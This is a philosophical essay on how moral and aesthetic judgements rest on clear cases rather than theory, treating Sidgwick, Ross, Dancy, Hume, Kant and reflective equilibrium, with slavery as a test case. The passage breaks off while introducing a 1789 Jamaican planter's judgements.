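Sidgwick wrote that ordinary morality may be "perfectly adequate to give practical guidance to common people in common circumstances", since most of what each rule prescribes is clear enough. He therefore accepted that agreement can guide action without a complete theory, but denied that it supplies principles certain enough to build a system of ethics on.

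### Why Sidgwick turned to utilitarianism

Sidgwick thought a utilitarian could explain both the rule and its exceptions. Breaking a promise disappoints someone who relied on it, and makes everyone a little less able to rely on other people. If circumstances have changed, breaking the promise disappoints different expectations from the ones it created. If people had to keep promises won by fraud, there would be more incentive to commit fraud. And there is little point in keeping a promise that injures the person it was meant to benefit. Sidgwick also observed that when people dispute the limits of a rule, each side usually argues that its own version does more good. He concluded that common-sense morality was already "unconsciously Utilitarian", and that utilitarianism was related to it roughly as a scientific technique is to a craftsman's trained instinct.

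Sidgwick recognised that this argument cannot be an ordinary proof. A utilitarian wants to overrule common-sense rules in some cases, so he can hardly deduce his principle from them. He can show only that the rules hold roughly, and that people need a further principle to decide the exceptions. Sidgwick also argued from an axiom of benevolence, which is that each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own. He believed this axiom met his conditions. Scholars dispute which argument mattered more to him. According to *Henry Sidgwick’s Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010), John Rawls thought Sidgwick relied on the fit between utilitarianism and common sense, whereas Peter Singer thought he relied on self-evident principles.

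Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, traces the gaps in both arguments to the same oversight. Sidgwick argued that because people give some weight to consequences, they give weight to nothing else. But most people would lie to an invalid to spare him great suffering, but not for a slight gain. They also think that a man who has injured somebody should compensate him before doing a slightly larger favour for a stranger. The axiom of benevolence has the same weakness. Nearly everyone agrees that other people's good counts, other things being equal, but utilitarians need the stronger claim that a person must always produce the greatest total good, which far fewer people accept.

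### Ross's duties, and two men owed nothing but a promise

In *The Right and the Good*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) supplied the idea that Hurka thinks Sidgwick lacked. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way comes upon an accident whose victims he could help. Kant held that promises admit no exceptions of this kind. G. E. Moore held that the man should do whatever produces the most good. Ross thought that the man has two duties, to keep his word and to relieve distress, and that the second is weightier here. The first duty still holds, so the man should feel some compunction about leaving his friend waiting and should make it up to him afterwards.

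Both duties are *pro tanto*, like the wrongness of the moral fixed points. Ross called them *prima facie* duties, and apologised for the phrase because it suggests things that only look like duties at first sight. He compared them to forces. Gravity always pulls a body in a certain direction, but where the body goes depends on all the forces acting on it. Likewise, what a person ought to do all things considered depends on everything morally important about the act.

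Ross's provisional list contained these duties:

- fidelity, or keeping promises, including the implied promise not to lie that people make when they start a conversation;
- reparation for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude for services received;
- justice, by which he meant distributing happiness according to merit;
- beneficence, or improving other people's lives;
- self-improvement in virtue and knowledge;
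- not injuring others, which he thought more binding than helping them.

Ross then included justice and self-improvement in a general duty to produce as much good as possible, leaving five duties. He thought these principles were self-evident, though not to a child or at first glance. A person learns that two and two make four by handling matches and balls, and then sees that it must be so. Ross thought that a person similarly sees that one promise gives him a duty, then that another does, and eventually that any promise would.

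The accident shows how this answers Sidgwick's demand for consistency. It would be contradictory to say that the man must, all things considered, both meet his friend and stay with the victims, but not to say that one fact counts in favour of going and another in favour of staying. On this reading, "promises ought to be kept" no longer needs an exception for every emergency. Hooker (2009), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, also finds common-sense principles more appealing when they identify considerations that can be outweighed.

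Ross used an example to show that the duty of fidelity is separate from the duty to do good. Keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him. Breaking it would produce 1,001 units for another man, to whom the promiser has promised nothing, and the other effects are equal. If the only duty were to produce the most good, the promiser would have to break his word for one extra unit. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify this, even if both benefits would go to the man who received the promise.

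A utilitarian can reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking it weakens that trust. Ross called the gain x and the loss y, so keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 − y. If x is 20 and y is 30, keeping it produces more good, 1,020 units against 971. But if the rival benefit is raised to 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces 1,021 after the loss of trust, and the utilitarian must again break it for one unit. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but he thought the promise still binding.

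A convinced utilitarian may accept the result and say that common sense is wrong when the difference is only one unit of good. This answer is not foolish, since nobody has much experience of comparing 1,000 units of good with 1,001. Ross's simpler version is harder to dismiss. If a man could do equal good by keeping his promise or by helping someone he had promised nothing, he should keep his promise. Ross said he had honestly tried to give up this conviction and could not. He treated the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, which theories must fit, though he allowed that reflection may show some of them to be mistaken.

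### Whether weighing guides anyone

Ross had no general rule for ranking duties. He thought that promises, reparation and gratitude usually carry a good deal of weight, but for judging particular cases he quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". He therefore regarded such judgments as only probable opinions, and he called the right act a "fortunate act" because doing it is partly a matter of luck. Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory that does not explain how to weigh its principles is only "half a conception".

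The complaint has some force in harder versions of the roadside case. Suppose the friend is waiting for a lift to a court hearing about the custody of his child, the victims have broken wrists, and another driver has already stopped. Two people who accept Ross's list already know which facts matter, but they may still disagree about what the man should do, and neither can use the list to show the other his mistake.

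Even so, they have usefully agreed that the man may neither drive past out of boredom nor forget about whomever he fails. David McNaughton, in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, points out that whenever two acts would do about equal good, a separate duty decides between them, as in Ross's simpler case. He also finds hints in Ross of a partial ranking, in which some duties start with more weight than others. On one reading, no benefit, however large, could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise. McNaughton finds this implausible for promises but more plausible for killing an innocent child.

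Utilitarians have to weigh things too. Sidgwick admitted that he could compare even two of his own pleasures only roughly, and Hurka asks why he treated this as an inconvenience but the same vagueness in common-sense morality as a serious defect. One possible answer is that a utilitarian is usually uncertain about facts he could in principle discover, whereas Ross's two disputants may know every fact and still disagree. Hurka replies that Sidgwick never explained why this difference should matter. It matters to people trying to settle a dispute, because they can look for missing facts, but it does not show that Ross was wrong about what their duties are.

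Hurka thinks Sidgwick's objection about boundaries is more serious. If a person knows by intuition that promises bind, it seems he should also know what counts as a binding promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* retells cases of this kind that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge raised against Ross in 1932. A man promises to replace a string on a friend's violin, but the friend falls ill and can never play again. Another man promises money to a beggar who turns out to be a rich miser. A woman promises to pay a poor man a hundred dollars in six months, but he wins the lottery before she pays.

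Ross replied that the two friends had tacitly assumed that the violin would still be of use, and that the miser had broken an implied promise to tell the truth. The second reply works because the miser lied, but it would be weaker if he had only worn old clothes and let people draw their own conclusions. For the lottery winner, Ross suggested that the woman had promised to pay a *poor* man, though he added that a person with a very delicate sense of honour might consider paying anyway. He seems to be choosing whichever reading of the promise gives the sensible answer. A utilitarian can at least explain why that answer is sensible, because the money would no longer do much good.

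Ross had a better case, in which a dying man gives his property to a friend who promises to pass it on to a third person. The third person knows nothing about it, and somebody else could make better use of the property. If the friend gives it to the person who could use it better, nobody feels disappointed and nobody's trust suffers, but Ross called such a breach "outrageous", and most people would probably agree. Some of Moore's successors reply that breaking a promise is bad in itself, so they must subtract something from the 1,001 units. They can then agree with Ross about nearly every case, but they must weigh the badness of a broken promise against pleasure and knowledge, and they have no rule for that either.

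### An unconnected heap

Sidgwick had already complained that the rules of common-sense morality look like "an accidental aggregate of precepts", even if people could make them precise. In 1931, H. W. B. Joseph objected similarly to views like Ross's, saying that our obligations "are not a heap of unrelated obligations". If no principle underlies the list of duties, a critic cannot tell why gratitude belongs on it and, say, revenge does not.

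McNaughton answers that Ross organized his list by deriving many familiar duties from a few basic ones. Lying is usually wrong because it injures someone and breaks the implied promise to speak truthfully. A citizen should obey the law partly out of gratitude, partly because he has implicitly promised to, and partly because laws do good. People can therefore argue about whether a duty is basic or follows from another. McNaughton adds that a theory can be systematic without a single first principle, since Euclid's geometry has five axioms. The comparison holds only in part, because Ross's duties, unlike Euclid's axioms, often conflict with one another.

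Robert Audi has tried to give Ross's list of duties a foundation. Ross said that his principles could not be proved and did not need to be, but Audi thinks he confused these two claims. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Good in the Right* summarises Audi's account, a proposition is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and self-evidence does not rule out also inferring it from something else. Audi (2004), in *The Good in the Right*, therefore grounds Ross's duties in Kant's categorical imperative, chiefly in the version that requires people to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Kant's principle can explain why promises bind, even to someone who already knew that they do without having heard of Kant.

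Audi's proposal answers the charge that the duties have nothing in common. It is less useful to the man on the road, because his friend and the accident victims are all ends in themselves. Even if the Kantian principle did settle what he should do, he would have to decide whether to trust it over his considered verdict when the two conflicted, and Ross would have trusted the verdict.

Michael Huemer, in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), defends moral beliefs more directly, arguing that if something seems true to a person, he has some justification for believing it unless he has grounds for doubt. On this view, people may rely on the conviction that promises bind even if it doesn't satisfy all four of Sidgwick's conditions, and a list of such convictions is not suspect merely because it is a list. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2020) similarly defend reliance on moral intuitions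 as an established way of forming beliefs, much as other philosophers have defended reliance on the senses. These are good replies to someone who demands a system before he will believe anything, but two people whose intuitions about the weight of a promise differ can both appeal to them.

### Dancy and the step from cases to rules

Ross thought that a person could go from seeing that particular promises bind to knowing that every promise binds, at least *pro tanto*. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that this step is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as a generalist about *pro tanto* duties and a particularist about what one should do overall. Dancy is a particularist about both. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it.

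Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, uses pleasure to explain the view. Things are usually better when somebody enjoys them. But if a man enjoys watching another person suffer, his pleasure makes the situation worse, even if the victim never learns of it. It would be a mistake to call his pleasure a good that the suffering outweighs. Dancy gives an example closer to promising. A woman who has borrowed a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to him, but if she discovers that he stole it from a library, she has no reason at all to give it back to him.

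Dancy thinks all reasons behave this way, including reasons for belief. Something's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. On this view, moral principles are "at best crutches" (Dancy, *Moral Particularism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and relying on them can lead a person into error.

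If Dancy is right, a person can be certain that he ought to have kept last week's promise without knowing that his next promise will give him even a slight reason to act. He cannot turn the clear case into a rule by assuming that having promised will count the same way in a new case. He would have to look at the new case as a whole, perhaps comparing it with the old one.

Ross's defenders can accept many of Dancy's examples. People who play the card game Cheat have to lie, and McNaughton agrees that there may be nothing wrong with their lies. But Ross never treated the wrongness of lying as basic. The players have cancelled the usual understanding that they will tell the truth, and they do not harm one another, so neither of his reasons against lying applies. The same reply covers the stolen book if the friend had no right to lend it. A defender can therefore keep looking for a deeper feature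 that always counts the same way, though Dancy can respond by looking for a case in which it does not.

Promises made under threat test this defence. A generalist can say that only a *freely given* promise creates a duty. Dancy answers that the reason to act is that one promised, and that the absence of a threat allows this fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. The distinction is plausible, but it does not rule out principles. As Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued, a principle can include both the reason and the conditions under which it counts: a promise gives its maker a reason to keep it, unless he made it under threat. To defeat every such principle, Dancy needs to show that nobody could complete the list of conditions. Sidgwick's survey gives him some support, because people could not agree on the conditions for promises, but their disagreement does not show that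 the list is endless.

Dancy also allows that a few features may always count against an act, such as causing an unwilling victim gratuitous pain. Cruelty is therefore a safer case to generalise from than promising. If it was wrong to torture one child for fun, we can be fairly sure that it would be wrong to torture another. Knowing that one book should have been returned doesn't settle whether the next one should be, because that may depend on where it came from.

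## Milton and Ogilby: the comparison with judgements of beauty

If Dancy is right, a person can be certain about one case without having a rule that covers the next. Few people find this odd in the arts, though it sounds suspicious in ethics. Many readers are certain that Milton's *Paradise Lost* is a great poem, though they could not define greatness in poetry and would distrust anyone who offered a formula for it. Perhaps people recognise wrongs in the same way and do not need a theory of the good to do so.

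The eighteenth-century British philosophers Francis Hutcheson and David Hume went beyond this comparison and held that judgements of virtue are themselves judgements of taste, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) explains. On their view, a person considers an action and feels pleasure or displeasure that has nothing to do with his own interests. Reasoning may have to come before the feeling, since a juror who has the facts wrong will be angry with the wrong man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* quotes Hume's remark that people often need "much reasoning" before they can feel the right sentiment about a work of art, and that moral beauty is mostly like this.

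### Hume's standard of taste

In "Of the Standard of Taste", Hume starts from the proverb that it is fruitless to dispute about tastes, and gives the argument for it. An opinion is about something outside itself, so if a thousand people hold different opinions on one matter, only one of them can be right. A feeling isn't, so if beauty is only a feeling that an object causes, a thousand readers who feel differently about a poem may all be right. Looking for the poem's real beauty is then as pointless as asking whether a dish is really sweet or bitter.

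Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling, but he denies that all tastes are equal. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century translator of Virgil and Homer whose verse had become a joke. Hume says that anyone who ranked him equal to Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. People forget the proverb that there is no disputing about taste when one work is far better than another, though they accept it when the two are nearly equal.

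Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan, the tinker who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. But Bunyan's book is still a classic, few people now read Addison, and many critics would reverse the ranking. Hume was as sure of this case as he was of Milton and Ogilby, so it is risky to rely on a case just because everyone in one's own circle finds it clear.

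Hume thinks that critics learn the rules of good writing from experience, by observing what has pleased readers in all countries and ages. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes the serious with the comic and keeps interrupting his own stories, but readers love him. Hume thinks they enjoy his energy and invention enough to forgive these faults. If readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults, Hume argues, critics would have to give up the rule that condemned them.

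One reader's pleasure is weak evidence that a work is good, because he may be tired, envious of the author or following a fashion. Hume therefore relies on works that have outlasted such influences. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, and readers in Paris and London still admired him in Hume's time. A bad poet's friends can make him famous for a few years, but not among foreigners and later generations. These readers' judgements are less independent than Hume suggests, since schoolmasters in Paris and London taught Homer as part of one tradition.

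Hume claims that such verdicts last longer than theories. Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes may each give way to the next philosopher, he says, but everyone still admires Terence and Virgil. Terence is a weak example, because hardly anyone reads his comedies for pleasure now. Still, if Hume is broadly right, it is reasonable to be surer that a few poems are great than of any theory of what makes them great.

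Hume explains disagreement with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls this ability to detect small ingredients *delicacy*. A good critic also needs practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice, and enough good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Hume concludes that the joint verdict of such critics "is the true standard of taste and beauty".

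### Whether good critics and good poems define each other

This standard looks circular. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes Peter Kivy's version of the charge: good works are the ones good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are the ones who approve good works. Good sense and freedom from prejudice cause little trouble, because people can check for them outside the arts. Delicacy is harder to check for independently, because a delicate critic notices what is fine in a poem, and apparently only delicate critics can tell us what is fine.

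Windsor replies that the test of time comes first, because anyone can find out which works have pleased many ages and nations without deciding who is a good critic. People can then draw rough rules from those works and use them to test critics. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand is much too large for its distance. The other hadn't noticed, but agrees that this is a fault in an Italian baroque painting. After several such exchanges, he has good reason to trust his companion's eye over his own. Such a rule serves the same purpose as the key in the barrel, but it is weaker evidence, because a cubist could paint the same hand without fault.

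This breaks the circle, but the test of time is unreliable. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered his reputation only in the early twentieth, so anyone applying the test in 1850 would have misjudged him. Hume also took his classics from a single Western tradition. Windsor suggests replacing the one standard with separate "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own classics and good critics. This is sensible for painting and dance music, but in ethics it would give a slave-owning society its own moral experts, whom no outsider could correct.

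Aristotle's reliance on a good upbringing raises the same problem in ethics, and some of Hume's marks help. Before settling the moral question, people can check whether a judge knows the facts, has listened to both sides and has nothing to gain. The test of time helps much less, because a cruel practice can survive when its victims have no say, whereas Homer's poems survived because readers went on enjoying them.

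### Clear extremes and a disputed middle

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* rejects even Hume's clear case. It argues that even very similar works have incommensurable aesthetic qualities, meaning that the qualities have no common measure. If so, no comparison of those qualities has a rational basis.

The argument that ranking poets requires a common measure is more convincing for well-matched poets than for Milton and Ogilby. Suppose a reader marks poets out of ten for metre, invention and force of language, and gives Milton 9, 8 and 9 and Ogilby 4, 2 and 3. Milton wins however much weight each quality gets, so the reader can rank them without a common measure. But if one poet gets 9, 4 and 6 and another gets 5, 8 and 6, the first wins for a reader who cares more about metre, and the second for one who cares more about invention.

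Many hard moral cases, such as the harder versions of Ross's roadside accident, resemble the second pair. Killing the sleeping stranger is more like the first pair, because only the money counts in favour of it, and hardly anyone would give the money enough weight to justify the killing. People can therefore agree about the extremes without having a theory, and their disagreement about the middle is no reason to doubt their judgements about the extremes. But people who agree may all have left something out, just as a slave-owner will find some cases very clear because he gives no weight to a slave's interests.

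Hume thought people learn to judge by comparing. Someone who has seen only crude paintings admires them because he has nothing better to compare them with. Experience of many cases probably helps in ethics too. A magistrate who has sentenced hundreds of thieves should be better than a beginner at telling a serious theft from a minor one, though he may also have become hardened to the people he sentences.

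Hume thinks some differences of taste are nobody's fault, and that no standard can decide between them. They come from temperament and from the customs of one's age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he chooses a favourite author much as he chooses a friend. His country's customs make it harder for him to enjoy a story in which princesses fetch water from a spring. Ethics also allows some differences of this kind. One person may admire courage more than gentleness, or give his life to medicine rather than music, and nobody has to prove him wrong. But indifference to cruelty is much harder to excuse as a matter of temperament.

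### No rule proves that a poem is good

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of judging without rules in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he set two basic conditions for a judgement of taste, subjectivity and universality. The judgement is subjective because it rests on a feeling of pleasure. It is universal because anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone else agree, rather than predicting that they will, and thinks that people who disagree lack taste.

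For Kant, someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree, yet cannot prove the judgement right, because they have no concept of beauty from which it would follow. Kant wrote that if a poem failed to please him, he would stop his ears against the critics' rules and sooner believe the rules false than let them decide for him. He justified the demand for agreement by arguing that pleasure in beauty comes from the free play of mental faculties that everyone shares, and not from anybody's private wants. But he based moral judgement on a principle, the categorical imperative, so his view of ethics does not support people who hope to do without one.

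The British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) made a related argument in *Aesthetic Concepts* about words like "delicate", "balanced" and "tragic". He argued that no list of neutral features, such as colours, shapes or the number of lines, can guarantee that one of these words applies. Neutral features can only rule a word out. *Aesthetic Appraisal* notes, for example, that dull objects cannot be garish. A critic can still give reasons. He may point to the thin curve that makes a vase delicate, but he does this to help others see the delicacy, not to give them a premise from which to infer it. Arnold Isenberg had called such remarks "directions for perceiving". He observed that nobody would promise in advance to like a painting better for having a wavelike contour, even if that contour makes one particular painting good.

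Two later philosophers tried to defend critical principles. Stephen Davies limited them to types of work, such as Hollywood Westerns, and John Bender treated them as tendencies with exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that critics could learn such principles only by observing which works are good, so they must be able to judge works without them. This is convincing, and it suggests that people might also be able to judge clear moral cases before they have moral principles. But the encyclopedia goes too far when it adds that a principle can be no sounder than the observations behind it. The average of a hundred measurements is usually more accurate than a single measurement, and a rule drawn from many verdicts may likewise be a good reason to reconsider a verdict that somebody gave in a bad mood.

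The encyclopedia also suggests that moral concepts may work as Sibley described. But anyone who hears that a man killed a sleeping stranger for the money in his coat knows enough to condemn him. Someone who hears that a poem tells the story of Adam and Eve in more than ten thousand lines of blank verse can't tell whether it is any good until he reads it. In ethics, people can agree about a neutral description, send it to strangers and apply it to the next case, while in the arts they can agree only about the works themselves. Clear moral cases are therefore more useful than clear cases of beauty, and ethics is probably closer to having rules. A particularist like Dancy would answer that the description is enough only because the hearer assumes there is nothing unusual about the killing.

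### Values and colours

In two essays from the 1980s, the philosopher John McDowell compared values, both moral and aesthetic, with colours. Mackie thought that people project values onto the world. McDowell objected that a property can depend on human responses without being a projection. A tomato is red because it looks red to normal people in daylight. Nobody could explain redness without mentioning how things look, but the tomato is still red in a closed cupboard, and a person can be mistaken about its colour. McDowell suggested that beauty and cruelty are similarly there to notice, though only for creatures with the right sensibility. He allowed one difference. Red things cause people to see red, whereas a cruel act *merits* indignation, whether or not anyone feels it.

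Crispin Wright objected that we can identify normal observers of colour without making any judgement about colours, roughly by taking most people in ordinary light, but we have to make a moral judgement to identify the people who respond to cruelty as it merits. This is much the same circle as Hume's, except that moral judgement has no independent test like emptying the barrel in his story of the wine tasters. McDowell would not have been much troubled, because he did not think anyone could judge moral responses from a standpoint outside morality. His account describes what moral truth might consist in if people have the right sensibility, but it gives less help to two people who each think the other's sensibility is defective.

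The comparison may also weaken the moral realist's case. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* discusses Don Loeb's worry that moral realism is uncomfortably similar to realism about delicious food, a view that seems silly. Paul Boghossian argues that judgements of beauty do not differ in kind from judgements of flavour. If he is right, defending moral judgements by comparing them with judgements of beauty also likens them to a preference for one ice cream over another.

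### What people like, and what they say when others disagree

Hume's claim that some forms naturally please almost everyone has some experimental support. In *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) collected 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in 10 countries. Participants rated how pleasant they found randomly generated rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours and pairs of musical notes. The researchers measured how closely preferences matched between each pair of countries, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.84 for rectangles, with squares the general favourite, and 0.77 for curves, but only 0.25 for two notes played one after the other. People within a single country were also inconsistent about these short melodies, so some of the disagreement may be noise. The participants were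 all online and had probably encountered much of the same global media, which may explain some of the agreement. The study also didn't test complex works such as *Paradise Lost*.

People can like the same things without thinking that anyone who disagrees is wrong. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested whether people make the demand Kant described. They asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to name something they found very beautiful, then imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7 per cent said that one was correct and the other was not, while 41 per cent said both were correct and 52 per cent said it made no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia.

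The wording may have encouraged these answers, because two people can both be right about what they *find* beautiful. Cova and colleagues therefore asked 214 Americans a similar question about either a painting or the shape of a distant tower. About 70 per cent said that only one person could be correct about the tower, but 13 per cent said so about the painting. The figure for the painting rose to 23 per cent when another group read about people who said that a painting was or was not beautiful, so the wording mattered, but most people still did not think that either side had to be wrong.

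In *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, Contesi, Terrone and colleagues object that these surveys measured what people say they believe, not how they behave. People who recite the proverb about taste also argue about paintings, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as ridiculous. Contesi and colleagues compare these people to employers who sincerely reject racism but pass over applicants with black-sounding names. The criticism is fair because Hume's puzzle was about this mismatch, but the behaviour has more than one explanation. Cova and colleagues suggest that people may argue about art to change one another's feelings, and may admire good taste because they think it shows intelligence or character.

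People seem to treat morality differently from taste. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave American students statements about facts, morals, conventions and tastes, and asked whether somebody who disagreed with them must be mistaken. The students rated moral statements almost as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than statements of taste. One statement of taste, very close to Hume's example, was that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, who wrote *The Da Vinci Code*. The students mostly regarded it as opinion.

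Goodwin and Darley's participants were confident that it is objectively wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, but they tended to regard abortion and euthanasia as matters of opinion. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people are more likely to call a moral belief objective when they think most others share it. So ordinary people seem to infer objectivity from agreement, whether or not the inference is sound.

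Even their confidence about killing has limits. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students about a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. If two people from the students' own culture disagreed about whether this was wrong, the students tended to say that one of them must be mistaken. They were less inclined to say so if one of the two came from an isolated tribe, and less still if he came from another planet and had a very different psychology. Presumably most of the students condemned the stabbing in every case but became less sure that everyone else had to.

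### Disputes that people cannot leave unsettled

Kant called the judgement of beauty "merely contemplative", because it does not give a person any desire to act. Two friends can drop a disagreement about Milton, but it is harder for two neighbours to drop one about whether a man may beat his wife, because her safety depends on which of them gets his way.

Cullity (2018), in *Objectivity and Shared Experience*, traces the objectivity of aesthetic and moral judgements to different sources. Aesthetic judgements can be objective because an artist is trying to communicate something and may succeed or fail. The objectivity of moral judgements comes from the requirement that people treat one another in ways they can justify to one another. A reader owes Ogilby's admirers no explanation for not reading his Virgil, but the man who killed for the coat owes the stranger's family an explanation that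 doesn't appeal to differences in taste.

Disputes about beauty can also be practical. Cullity points out that great works of art give everyone reasons to preserve them, so people's disagreement about beauty matters when a town has to decide whether to demolish an old church. But the losing side there loses only a building, while people can lose their lives or freedom in a dispute about whom it is permissible to kill or own. These higher stakes make moral agreement more urgent than agreement about art and give the stronger party a motive to claim that everyone agrees, but they don't make the agreed verdict any more likely to be true.

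Hume was happy to overlook old-fashioned clothes and false theories in a poem, but he thought the inhumanity of some of Homer's heroes spoiled the work. He said a reader can enter into a poet's mistaken opinions fairly easily but needs "a very violent effort" to change his moral feelings. He also thought a man confident of his moral standard was right not to bend it for any writer. Yet Hume said that such feelings become fixed through "long custom", and custom can fix bad ones just as firmly. In the *Iliad*, Achilles and Agamemnon quarrel over who should keep a captured woman. Homer's first listeners had lived with slavery all their lives, and they probably felt as sure of their moral standard as Hume did of his.

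## Slavery: when the shared conviction was wrong

In April 1864, President Abraham Lincoln wrote to a Kentucky newspaper editor: "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." He treated slavery as a clear case and offered no argument. His sentence has the form that Evers and Streumer think such claims should take: if anything is wrong, slavery is. Hardly anyone today would disagree, but Homer's first listeners would have, and so would Aristotle, who argued in the *Politics* that some people lack the ability to deliberate and are better off belonging to someone who has it.

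Aristotle's view was ordinary for most of recorded history. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and slaves sometimes attacked it, but nobody sustained a moral campaign against it until the British abolitionists of the eighteenth century. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* reports that European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic. Between 10 and 15 per cent of them, or 1.2 to 1.8 million people, died on the voyage.

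Respectable people once agreed, with confidence, that slavery was acceptable, and they were wrong. Anyone who relies on agreement about clear cases has to explain that error. People today also need a way to identify their own mistaken convictions if they are to trust the rest. Most moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium for this.

### Rawls's method

John Rawls described the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), adapting an idea of Nelson Goodman's about logic. Goodman thought that people amend a rule of inference if it permits an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. Rawls proposed that people adjust their moral judgements and principles to each other in the same way. They reach reflective equilibrium when their judgements and principles agree and they know how the principles lead to the judgements.

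According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls accepted only *considered judgements*, which a person makes when he is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also discarded judgements that people make with hesitation. A considered judgement can be as specific as a judgement about a single sale of a child, or as general as the belief that all people are equal.

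People hold some considered judgements so firmly that they expect any theory to match them. Rawls's examples were that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called these judgements "provisional fixed points", provisional because he thought people might have to give up any of them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, by contrast, think that no moral system could lack the fixed points they propose.

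A person reaches a *narrow* equilibrium by finding principles that fit the judgements he already has, with a few irregularities smoothed out. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares this to writing a grammar of the way someone speaks. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, a person must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as psychology, economics and what a person is. His views may end up very different from those he started with. Rawls even thought people might change judgements that fit their principles perfectly, because they might dislike a principle once they saw it written down. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, points out that Rawls cut this remark from the revised edition of his book.

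### A modern reader's judgements

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate the method with an imaginary woman who is deciding what to think about taxes. The same steps work for slavery. Suppose a modern reader starts with these judgements:

- It was wrong to sell a child away from her mother.
- It was wrong to make someone work for life because her mother had been a slave.
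- Slavery would be wrong even if the owners gained more than the slaves lost.
- A country may conscript soldiers to resist an invasion.
- A prison may make convicts work without pay.

She is calm, she has read some history and she owns no prisons, so all five pass the filter.

She first tries the principle that nobody may make another person work against his will. It accounts for her judgements about slaves, but it also forbids conscription. Next she tries utilitarianism, which allows conscription and condemns slavery as it actually was, since the slaves lost far more than the owners gained. But utilitarianism conflicts with her belief that slavery would be wrong even if the owners had gained more than the slaves lost.

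In 1979 the utilitarian R. M. Hare imagined an island whose slaves live better than their free neighbours, and accepted that a utilitarian should not abolish slavery there. He added that real slave societies are nothing like this, so it is good that people feel slavery is always wrong. In Eggleston's variant of the method, utilitarianism can count this in its favour, because a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by implying it or by implying that it is good for people to have it. This will not satisfy a reader who thinks slavery on the island would be unjust, because Hare tells her only that her belief is useful.

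She then tries Rawls's own test, which is whether people would accept an arrangement without knowing their position in it. Nobody who might turn out to be a slave would accept slavery, but people might accept conscription by lot. Unpaid prison labour now troubles her. She remembers that the amendment abolishing slavery in the United States made an exception for convicted criminals, and that southern states used the exception to lease convicts, most of them black, to private employers. She gives up her judgement about convicts.

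So she used the clear case to correct a doubtful one, and she can now explain why slavery differs from conscription. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this kind of understanding is the best reason for using the method. On Prior's reading, Plato wanted something close to it when he asked for an account as well as a true belief. But she was never going to revise her conviction about slavery, and a person can protect a false conviction in the same way.

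### A planter's judgements

Suppose a Jamaican sugar planter in 1789 thinks it wicked to enslave an Englishman, as North African pirates had often done. He despises masters who starve or maim their slaves, and he believes that nobody should take lawfully bought property without paying for it. He is also sure that he may own Africans.

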